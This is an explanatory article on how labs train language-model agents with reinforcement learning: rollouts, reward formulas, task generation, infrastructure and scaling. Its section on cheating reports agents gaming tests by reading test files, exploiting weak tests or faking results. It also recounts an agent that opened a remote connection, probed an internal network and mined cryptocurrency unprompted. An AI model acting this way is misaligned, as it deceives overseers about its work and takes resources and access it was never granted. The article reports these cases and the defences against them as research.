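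When the only score comes at the end, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. In a successful attempt, a pointless file search and the edit that fixed the bug both get +1. This should partly average out over many attempts, since pointless searches also occur in failed ones. Labs also vary the formula. Moonshot's versions for Kimi K2 and its successor subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.5 and −0.5 in the four-attempt example.

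Agentic RL seems to give small models some new ability, as well as making them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained and untrained models of up to about 8 billion parameters, giving both many attempts at each task. If training improved only reliability, the untrained models should have caught up as the number of attempts grew, but the trained models stayed ahead under GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm. Frontier models are more than a hundred times as large and might behave differently.

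### One rollout from start to finish

The loop that agents now train in began as a way of writing prompts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. Its lead author is the Yao Shunyu who later spoke at AGI-Next. A thought is text in which the model plans or assesses its progress, and it changes nothing outside the context. An action does something in the environment, which returns an observation. To answer questions with Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters.

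Suppose the tax bug were one of Xiaomi's training tasks. The harness would offer the model three tools: one to run commands, one to replace text in a file and one to finish. One of the four rollouts might then go as follows:

1. The model reads the bug report and writes a thought: the shop may be calculating tax both before and after the discount. It runs a search for "tax", and the observation is a list of two files.
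2. It opens both files and finds that each one adds tax. It writes a short script that reproduces the double charge.
3. It deletes the second calculation and runs the tests. One fails because an invoice no longer shows the tax.
4. The model reads the failure, edits the invoice code to use the first calculation, and runs the tests again. They pass, and it calls the finish tool.
5. The training system runs its own tests and gives the rollout a score of 1. Once the other three rollouts have finished, it calculates the advantages and updates the model.

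The update raises the probability of the thoughts and tool calls in this rollout. It excludes the file contents and test results because the environment produced them. Xiaomi gave the model very short instructions and no set procedure so that it could find effective ways of working during training.

In 2022 it was not obvious that training would beat prompting. Yao and colleagues' ReAct prompts, which mixed thoughts with actions, outperformed agents trained by imitation or RL by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the success in such tasks to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. It also found that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance.

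ReAct also failed in ways that training might correct. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of its wrong answers to Wikipedia questions and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, often loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. A rollout stuck in a loop scores 0, so RL directly discourages looping. Even without RL, training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories made it perform better than a 62-billion-parameter model that was only prompted.

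Fixing the tax bug takes about ten steps, but agents now run for much longer. Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in 672 tool calls over 4.3 hours. The compiler passed all 233 hidden tests for a Peking University course project that usually takes a student several weeks. At turn 512, the model reorganised the code and broke two tests that had been passing, then found and repaired the fault.

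Runs of this length can fill the context window. During training, Moonshot sets a token budget for each type of task, then cuts off and penalizes any response that exceeds it, so the model learns to use fewer tokens. When an agent is working for a user, cutting it off would waste the work it had done. Xiaomi's harness instead prompts the model to summarize the history, saves the full version to a file the model can consult later, and continues from the summary alone. It may do this when the window is only 30% full. In the formal terms above, the policy acts on a shortened history, and anything the summary omits is hidden again until the agent looks it up.

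Xiaomi found that this improved accuracy on research tasks by 5–10%, apparently because models make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. A more drastic reset, based on DeepSeek's practice of discarding old tool calls, raised MiMo-V2-Flash's score from 45.4 to 58.3 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from the harness.

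### Where the practice tasks come from

Training a model to act requires examples of whole trajectories, including every tool call and its result. People rarely record their work this way, whereas the internet has plenty of the single replies that a chat model can learn to imitate. For Kimi K2, Moonshot generated these trajectories artificially. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to invent over 20,000 more, in fields ranging from financial trading to robot control. It then created thousands of simulated agents by combining different sets of tools and instructions, and wrote tasks for each agent, with criteria for success.

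Other language models simulated users with different personalities. A separate program simulated the tools, tracking what each call had changed and sometimes returning an error or a partial result. A judge then compared each trajectory with the success criteria, and Moonshot kept only those that passed. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to imitate the resulting tens of thousands of examples before starting RL.

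The weakness is that a simulated booking system behaves the way a language model predicts booking systems behave. Moonshot acknowledges this problem, and for coding it used real computers that ran real tests, with capacity for more than 10,000 at once. Simulated tasks can also be impossible, for example if one requires a tool that doesn't exist. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a way to prevent this. The models' developers map which tools supply the information that other tools need. For example, a flight search might return the flight number that a booking tool requires. Every task is a path through this map.

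According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), controlling task difficulty is a recurring problem. Xiaomi addressed this for its search agent by building questions from chains of linked facts. Lengthening the chain or describing each fact more vaguely makes a question harder, and the correct answer is known from the start.

Xiaomi is unusually open about how many tasks it used to train MiMo-V2-Flash: 120,000 for coding, 150,000 for search and 50,000 for general tool use. Computers generated about 72% of the task descriptions, but the coding and search tasks, 84% of the total, took place in real environments, such as working software or the live web. Only the general tasks used simulated ones. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that several other labs also describe synthetic data as central to their agentic RL but release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made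 it. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training.

### Training an agent to manage other agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends agentic RL to a model that delegates. An orchestrator agent can create sub-agents, assign each a part of the job and run them in parallel. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, because when a job fails, it is unclear which agent was at fault, and training them all together would reward and punish the wrong ones. The orchestrator receives a sub-agent's report as an observation, like the output of any other tool.

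The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The last term scores the final result. The r(parallel) term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, since otherwise it tends to do everything itself. Used alone, this term would encourage reward hacking, where the orchestrator creates many sub-agents that do nothing useful, so r(finish) rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end delegation increases the reward only if it improves the final result.

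Moonshot also limits the length of a job in a way that favours good division of labour. It counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the count is 21, although the agents took 34 steps in total. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a trivial task would not lower the count, but splitting the 20-step task into two halves would reduce it to 11.

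With sub-agents, Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6 for the same model working alone. Most of that gain was available without sub-agents, since a single agent that discarded its old history when the context became too long scored 74.9. Sub-agents also help partly by keeping the context short, because each works in its own context and passes back only what the orchestrator needs. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts, sub-agents let the model reach a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

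### Merging specialists into one model

Training a model on one skill can damage another, which is a problem for a lab that wants one model to code, search, do mathematics and hold a conversation. Lin described this problem when Qwen tried to combine long reasoning with quick replies. Xiaomi trains the skills separately and then merges them, a method it introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash and used again for MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

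The recipe starts with imitation of millions of examples, covering conversation, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Xiaomi then trains a set of specialist teachers, mostly by RL, in areas such as mathematics, safety, coding and search. In the final stage, a single student attempts tasks from all these areas, and the teacher for each area scores every token the student writes. Xiaomi calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's, so it gets advice about the mistakes it actually makes. The advantage of token t is:

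Âₜ = log(pₜ / qₜ) + αB

Here pₜ is the probability the teacher gives the token, and qₜ is the student's. B is the ordinary advantage from the final score, as in GRPO, and α sets how much it counts. If the student gave a token a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 60%, the first term is log 3, or about +1.1, and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it only 2%, the term is about −2.3. A coding agent that opens the wrong file at step 4 can therefore be corrected at step 4, whereas GRPO alone would use a single score for the whole rollout.

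Other developers have adopted the idea. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve teachers, trained at this stage without the final score so that it learns from the teachers alone. For MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a frozen copy of the student to the teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) says this is meant to stop the student from drifting where the other teachers would push it into unfamiliar territory.

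The teachers apparently need a training history similar to the student's. *MOPD* (2026) tried replacing the mathematics teacher of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a larger, stronger Qwen model that had a different training history. Training became unstable, and in one version it collapsed after about 18 steps. If this holds generally, a lab has to train its own specialists with RL and cannot substitute a better model downloaded from someone else.

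MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests and fell short on four, although Xiaomi claims that merging preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every area. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench problems, the student scored 67.8% before merging and 73.4% afterwards, close to its RL-trained teacher's 74.2%. It therefore had most of its coding ability before this stage, although the examples it had imitated came from Xiaomi's own specialist models, which may have gone through RL themselves. The largest loss was on BrowseComp, a web-search test, where the best teacher scored 51.7 and the merged model 45.4. That teacher had learned by imitation rather than through agentic RL.

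## Why is an agent harder to train than a chatbot?

To train a chat model with RL, a lab needs prompts, a way to score replies, and enough chips to generate the replies, most of which are finished within minutes. An agent's attempt at a task can last for hours, can go wrong at any step, and needs its own computer. Several of the resulting problems also affect reasoning models, which write long answers, but tools and environments tend to make these problems worse.

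### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a job takes 100 steps that must all succeed. The chance of finishing the job is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. A gain in reliability too small to notice in a single reply can therefore turn a long job that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that any one of them ruins the job. Real agents can notice a failed test and try again, as MiMo-V2.5-Pro did while writing its compiler. An agent that made mistakes on 1% of steps but repaired nine in ten of those mistakes would do as well as one that made mistakes on 0.1% of steps and repaired none. Training an agent to repair its mistakes may therefore help as much as training it to make fewer.

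Some steps also matter much more than others. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's report on an agent called ROME, attributes most failures on long tasks to a few "crucial forks", such as choosing the right tool or correctly reading an important result. The team finds these forks by starting the model at different points along a successful trajectory. If the model fixed the tax bug 60% of the time when it started with the right file open, but only 5% when it had to find the file itself, finding the file would be the crucial step.

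Hard tasks are difficult to train on because the model may almost never complete one from the beginning, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of containing a success. ROME's training method starts the model near the end of a successful trajectory, lets it finish, and moves the starting point back as the model improves. On one very hard task, ordinary training produced only failures, but with the moving start, the model could solve the task from the beginning after about 75 training steps. Moving back one step at a time wastes many attempts if the decision that determines success comes early, so another version of the method starts from several points at once.

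Imitation training before RL helps too. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when this stage was skipped on search tasks, the model often broke the required format, and a growing share of its attempts ran too long and had to be cut off. But the trajectories a model imitates also contain mistakes. ROME's team left failed tool calls in the text the model read but did not train it to reproduce them, so it could learn how to respond to errors without learning to make them.

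### One score for 100,000 tokens

A rollout may contain 100,000 tokens, but a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is predictable, averaging about 0.08 bits for a task the model solves 1% of the time. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token.

When a long rollout receives a single score, it is hard to tell which of its many steps deserve the credit. Chat models also receive one score per reply, but a reply involves fewer decisions. GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage. A discount would give more credit to steps near the end, but it doesn't work token by token, because at 0.999 per token, a reward 100,000 tokens away is reduced to practically nothing.

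The ROME team therefore divides each rollout into chunks that typically end in a tool call, and applies the discount per chunk. A rollout has far fewer chunks than tokens, so early chunks still get a useful share of the credit. In a small-scale comparison with the team's own baseline algorithm, chunking made training steadier and raised success rates on both the training tasks and separate test tasks.

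However, a chunk's position is only a rough guide to its importance. If the crucial fork in the tax bug is opening the right file at step 2, the discount gives that step less credit than the routine test run at the end. The team also starts some training partway through a trajectory, which should compensate for some of this by concentrating practice on the forks. Xiaomi uses teachers to score every token, which is another way to get more information out of each rollout.

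Developers can also stop using tasks from which the model has nothing left to learn. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They left out any group of attempts that had all passed or all failed, and permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the highest success rate the model seemed able to reach.

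### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In the simplest form of RL, called synchronous training, the system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for all of them to finish and then updates the model. Suppose a batch has 64 rollouts, each with its own share of the chips. If 63 of them take 10 minutes and one takes 60, the chips do 690 minutes of work in the 3,840 minutes available, so the system uses only about 18% of its rollout capacity.

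Measured delays are less extreme but still large. According to *Seer* (2025), the period when only the slowest rollouts are still running can take up nearly half of total rollout time. *Let It Flow* cites earlier measurements in which rollouts accounted for roughly 70% of the cost of RL, and others in which interaction with the environment alone took more than 15% of training time. Agent training is especially prone to delays because rollouts vary in the number of steps, the amount of text per step and the time each tool takes to respond.

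Buying more chips does little to speed up the slowest rollouts. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, and *DORA* (2026) explains that the speed of this process depends mostly on how fast the chips can move data from memory, not how fast they can calculate. *Part II* (2025), which presents an asynchronous system called ROLL Flash, also notes that extra chips shorten the update step but barely affect the slowest rollouts. Dropping those rollouts doesn't solve the problem either. *DORA* describes them as indispensable because they contain so much to learn from, and a model trained only on quick attempts would get little practice at long jobs.

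Some developers keep synchronous training and try to reduce the waiting. *RollPacker* (2025) groups the prompts that produce long responses into a few separate rounds, so that fewer short responses have to wait for long ones. *Seer* uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The large model keeps changing during RL, so the guesses become less accurate unless the guessing method changes with it.

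Asynchronous training avoids most of the waiting by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time, on different chips. Finished rollouts go into a buffer, and the training system takes a batch whenever there are enough. In the example, the chips that finished after 10 minutes would immediately begin new rollouts. But the model then learns from outdated attempts. If the system updates the model every 10 minutes, the one-hour rollout began about six versions ago and may contain mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

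*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a rollout is running from the delay while it waits in the buffer. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, but long jobs still take a long time to run. The study found that accepting older rollouts slows learning early in training.

ROLL, the ROME team's training system, discards rollouts generated more than a set number of model versions ago. The team's algorithm learns from the remaining successes at full weight, but reduces the weight of a failure if the current model is unlikely to repeat it. It does this because steering a model away from many failures can push it toward useless tokens and eventually make training collapse.

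Developers disagree about how much asynchronous training harms the result. *RollPacker* reports that it often reduces accuracy, and *Seer* reports that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it is more reliable. Khatri and colleagues tested a setup that sends new parameters to the generating chips even in the middle of a response, and found that a maximum lag of eight updates worked best. This setup needed less computation than the more common asynchronous method to reach about the same final success rate. But both methods use outdated attempts, and the comparison used mathematics problems with responses of about 14,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about agents that run for hours.

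GRPO adds another delay because it cannot calculate advantages until every attempt in a group has finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that learns from a single attempt at each task.

### The same parameters, different probabilities

Labs usually generate rollouts with one program and train the model with another, because each is optimised for its task. The two programs round numbers and organise their calculations differently, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical. Algorithms like GRPO compare the updated model's probability for each token with the old model's, so they treat a rounding difference as a change in the model and wrongly correct for it.

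Khatri and colleagues dealt with this mismatch by using 32-bit numbers for the last layer of the network in both programs. With the same tasks and scoring, the estimated ceiling on the model's success rate rose from 52% to 61%. Once they had added their other improvements, the fix made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter dense model but still helped a larger mixture of experts. Some algorithms therefore seem to tolerate the mismatch better than others. The ROME team addresses it more directly by excluding any chunk on which the two programs disagree too much.

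A mixture of experts makes these comparisons even less reliable. A small part of the network, the router, chooses which experts process each token, and a slight change in the parameters can change a close choice. The updated model may then use different experts to calculate a token's probability, so the probability can change sharply.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, measured this effect for Alibaba's Qwen team. In a Qwen3 model with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters, a single RL update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response. With GRPO, this could prevent the model from learning properly. More generally, they found that training large models with GRPO could cause a collapse that was often irreversible, even after going back to an earlier saved copy and carefully adjusting the settings.

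Qwen's earlier remedy was to record which experts the old model had used and make the updated model use the same ones when calculating the probabilities. This worked, but it required more memory and communication between chips, and could limit how much of the model's capacity was available. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with an algorithm, GSPO, that calculates one ratio for the whole response:

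sᵢ = (pₙₑw / pₒₗd)^(1/Lᵢ)

Here pₙₑw and pₒₗd are the probabilities that the updated and old models give to the entire response, and Lᵢ is its length in tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the per-token ratios.

Suppose a successful response has three tokens, with ratios of 2, 0.5 and 1. With a clipping limit of 20%, GRPO gives them weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. GSPO takes the cube root of the product of the three ratios, which is 1, so all three tokens count equally. A jump in one token's probability therefore has much less effect on the update under GSPO, especially in a long response.

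GSPO trained the Qwen3 model stably without recording which experts were used, and reached higher scores than GRPO with the same amount of computation. Qwen used GSPO for its released Qwen3 models. The published tests covered mathematics and programming problems, not agent tasks. Khatri and colleagues later found that GSPO had a much higher performance ceiling than a widely used variant of GRPO, but they chose a third algorithm, CISPO, which did slightly better late in training.

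*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticises GSPO for using one ratio for all tokens, which makes it harder to credit each one correctly. That could be a serious weakness for agents, since a successful rollout may contain many bad steps. Zheng and colleagues had anticipated the problem and included a variant that can give tokens different advantages. ROME compromises between the two approaches by using one ratio per chunk.

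The field has not settled on a single remedy. In August 2026, *LEGO-RL* described a training system for coding agents that records which experts are used for each token, information that Qwen's older remedy requires. In September 2026, *ACLArena* used GSPO for all its tasks.

### Environments as a scarce input

Even a small environment needs many parts, which helps explain why Lin expects labs to compete on the quality of their environments. For a coding task, *Let It Flow* lists a written description, the source files, instructions for setting up an identical computer each time, commands to build and test the program, and the tests themselves. An environment for the tax bug would need the shop's code from before the fix, the right version of every library the code uses, some sample orders, and tests that can tell whether the shop charges tax once or twice. The library versions matter because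 a correct fix could fail the tests if a library changed.

The ROME team automated much of this work. One agent drafted tasks from old bug reports and other material, and a second built the environment and ran it. A third checked that a known solution passed, then looked for ways a wrong solution might also pass. For RL, the team began with about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept about 2,000. It selected tasks of moderate difficulty and rejected any whose tests didn't match their descriptions or that depended on unreliable outside services.

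Environments can also fail during training. The team found that most attempts that damaged training came from environmental noise, such as a brief service failure or a tool that gave inconsistent results. Such noise may make a good attempt fail or a bad one pass. The system discards these attempts and reruns the task.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a lab spends $480 on computation per task in each training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. If the lab uses the task five times, the total is $2,400. Mechanize argues that labs should therefore pay more for good tasks, which would benefit Mechanize as a maker of RL environments. The estimate also depends heavily on the price of tokens, and at the $3 per million that Xiaomi charged for MiMo-V2-Pro's output, 64 attempts would cost $96. The argument still has some merit, because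 a faulty task wastes all the computation a lab spends on it.

Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which draws on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs, also cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending with makers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures may not conflict, since the first is spending that had been discussed, not money already spent, and the second covers only certain suppliers.

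The interviews suggest that developers first built environments for mathematics and coding, and that demand is now growing for environments for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. Interviewees found it hard to maintain quality as the number of task builders grew, and named reward hacking as one of their biggest concerns.

### How agents learn to cheat

RL reinforces any behavior that scores well, including cheating. GRPO can make this worse on difficult tasks, since rare successes get larger advantages. If seven of eight attempts fail without cheating and the eighth passes by cheating, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65.

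An agent can cheat by finding the answer, such as a fix left in the project's later history, which is the leak Lin describes. If it can read the test files, it can also look up the expected results and write code that produces only those. The ROME team keeps the test files out of the environment until scoring.

Weak tests are a problem even when the agent cannot see them. If the tax test checks only one discount code, a program that corrects the total for only that code will pass. The ROME team found errors of logic or meaning in a "non-negligible fraction" of the expert demonstrations that had passed their tests. Training the model to imitate these demonstrations could have taught it the same errors before RL began.

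When Moonshot designed the scoring for Kimi K3, an open-weight model it introduced in July 2026, it assumed the model would try to cheat. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, gives examples from Moonshot's technical report. For tasks that require fast code for AI chips, the scoring system compares the code's speed and correctness with those of an expert's version. It also penalises tricks such as storing the results of earlier inputs or using less precise arithmetic. A web project gets no reward if it doesn't build or the model has faked the result. Rules like these can cover only the tricks that developers have seen or thought of.

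*Let It Flow* reports that during training, the ROME team's agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning over several training runs. Their times matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

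No one had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of RL with autonomous tool use. It is not reward hacking in the usual sense, since mining cryptocurrency would not help a program pass its tests, and it is unclear why training would have encouraged it. The matching logs are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence that RL caused the behaviour. Comparing the agent with the same model before RL would test that more directly.

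The team responded by creating tasks with hidden hazards, such as a chance to take a shortcut by changing protected system files, along with example trajectories that avoided them. A chat model can produce objectionable text during training, but it can't mine cryptocurrency because it has no access to a computer. A lab that trains agents gives the model that access, so it has to secure its own network against the model.

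### Building the infrastructure

ROLL is part of a larger system that ROME's developers called the Agentic Learning Ecosystem (ALE). The system also includes ROCK, which runs the environments, and iFlow CLI, the harness. ROCK gives each task its own sandbox, an isolated setting where the agent can run code. Each sandbox has its own limits on network access, and if an agent crashes or deletes its files, the damage stays inside. ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, and the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another system with similar capacity.

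ROLL reduces idle time by switching chips between generating rollouts and training. At first, all the chips generate rollouts. When enough rollouts have finished for an update, ROLL moves the unfinished ones onto some of the chips and uses the others for training. It then returns the training chips to generating rollouts. This suits agents well because rollouts need the most chips just after an update, when many start, and fewer when only a few slow ones remain.

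ALE also shows the model the same kind of history in training and in use. Performance can drop sharply if the harness in a finished product presents the model's history differently from the training system. ROCK intercepts the harness's requests and sends them to the model in training, so the team doesn't have to copy the harness's rules into ROLL. LEGO-RL and the system behind KAT-Coder-V2 work in a similar way, so their developers can train models in existing harnesses without rewriting them.

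ROME has 30 billion parameters and solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, well below the score of the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash. ROME's score doesn't measure how much ALE contributed, since it also reflects the model's data and training algorithm.

Moonshot needed far more sandboxes for Kimi K3. According to codepointer, training and evaluation created 51,219,741 of them from 1,505,678 starting configurations, or about 34 each. Containers, a common type of sandbox, share the core of the host computer's operating system, and aggressive agents caused crashes and deadlocks in that core. Moonshot therefore used small virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so an agent could do things like mount disks or start more virtual machines without affecting the host's operating system.

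An agent's sandbox is idle most of the time while the model writes. This idle time can take up about 98% of the sandbox's lifetime, so in a one-hour rollout it might be busy for little more than a minute. AgentENV, the software that runs K3's sandboxes, can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. While paused, a sandbox uses no processor time or memory. *NitroBox* reports that creating and resetting containers also takes up a significant part of rollout time.

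Fast pauses also help with slow rollouts. Moonshot stops generation when a set fraction of the rollouts has finished, then continues the others in the next round with their sandboxes unchanged. In the earlier example, the hour-long rollout would no longer hold up the other 63, but several versions of the model would have written parts of it. Moonshot adds a penalty to the training formula to limit the effect of the parts written by older versions. AgentENV can also copy a finished sandbox so the scoring system can run checks without altering the original.

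Moonshot and its partner kvcache-ai released AgentENV as open-source software on 27 July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other developers can now use the same sandboxes, but they still need tasks and chips. Codepointer reports that an RL experiment with a million-token context fits on a few hundred chips.

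### Can a lab predict what more training will achieve?

Before a lab commits to an expensive training run, it wants to know how good the model is likely to be. For pretraining, developers have well-tested ways to predict the result of a large run from smaller ones. Khatri and colleagues tried to bring the same predictability to RL, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. They described a model's progress with this curve:

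R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the model's success rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, M is the number of GPU-hours needed for half the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 61% and a B of 2. It will reach 43% after M hours, about 54% after twice as many and about 59% after four times as many. Another doubling can then add at most about 2 percentage points.

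In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the model's progress up to 100,000 hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points in either direction, so the 9-point gain from more precise arithmetic was probably not due to chance.

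Short trials can also be misleading. In the same study, larger batches and longer responses slowed the model's early progress but led to better results in the end. A lab that chose its method after a brief test might pick one with a lower limit on performance. Forecasting from a curve fitted to the early results helps to avoid this, but the forecasts still required data from a substantial part of each run, often half. They were also for methods that remained stable, whereas some of the alternatives became unstable as training continued.

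Agents are harder to train because their tools and environments can introduce failures that a mathematics problem does not have. A rising success rate may also be misleading if the agent has found a way to cheat. Khatri and colleagues left agentic RL for future work and measured success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, mostly in mathematics with some coding. Newer research may not have filled that gap. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, from September 2026, also uses mathematics for its tests.

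## Why did frontier models shrink and then grow again?

A lab can estimate how much computation a pretraining run will take before it starts, using only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition performed as the token passes through the network. About four more are needed when training works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. The formula ignores some work, such as comparing distant tokens in a long text, but it is good enough for comparing models.

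According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens, took about 6.8 × 10²⁴, more than twice as many. Both models have slightly over a trillion parameters in total, but the formula uses only the active ones.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

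With a fixed amount of computation, a lab can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. OpenAI's early research favoured larger models, and GPT-3 was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that labs were making their models too large for the data, and that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results for a given amount of computation. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train.

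It is less clear how the ratio applies to a mixture of experts. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of small Greek-English models, the mixtures of experts received about 25 tokens per active parameter but only 4 to 7 per total parameter. Kimi K2 received 484 tokens per active parameter and about 15 per total parameter. Moonshot therefore trained it on 24 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends if only active parameters count, but about three-quarters as many if all parameters count. DeepMind derived the ratio from dense models, where the two counts are the same, so the ratio alone doesn't show which count to use.

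The Chinchilla ratio also accounts only for the computation used in training. A model in use needs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes, and a popular model processes many tokens. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A model half its size becomes equally good after 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model takes 25% more computation to train but saves 100 billion operations on every token in use, so it makes up the difference after 3 trillion tokens. Hunter Alpha, the test version of Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Pro*, processed more than a trillion tokens in about a week. Training a small model far past the Chinchilla ratio is called overtraining, and it is usually the sensible choice for a company with many users.

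### How Epoch AI worked out that models had shrunk

Part of Erdil's evidence in December 2024 came from open-weight models. The two best at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters and outperformed the original GPT-4. For closed models, Erdil inferred size from price and speed. A chip must read a model's active parameters from memory to generate each token, so a smaller model is usually faster and cheaper on the same hardware.

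OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o generated 100 to 150. Erdil modelled how scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens a second and $15 per million output tokens, so Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

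Outsiders don't know the companies' profit margins or how efficient their software is, which weakens size estimates that depend on them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tried a method that depends on neither. Li asked models about obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it can answer reliably only if it has stored them. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

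GPT-4 scored 68.6% on these questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%. On Li's scale, that makes GPT-4o about 1.6 times smaller than GPT-4, whereas Erdil's figures imply it is about nine times smaller. Both methods indicate that the model shrank, but the amount is uncertain because Li's estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

Erdil attributes the shrinking mainly to demand. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, companies had far more users than they had expected, which made it worthwhile to overtrain smaller models. They could also make smaller models by distillation, as Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models gave labs more reason to keep models small, because the cost per token matters more when a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees. Labs could also use computation to produce better training data instead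 of training a larger model.

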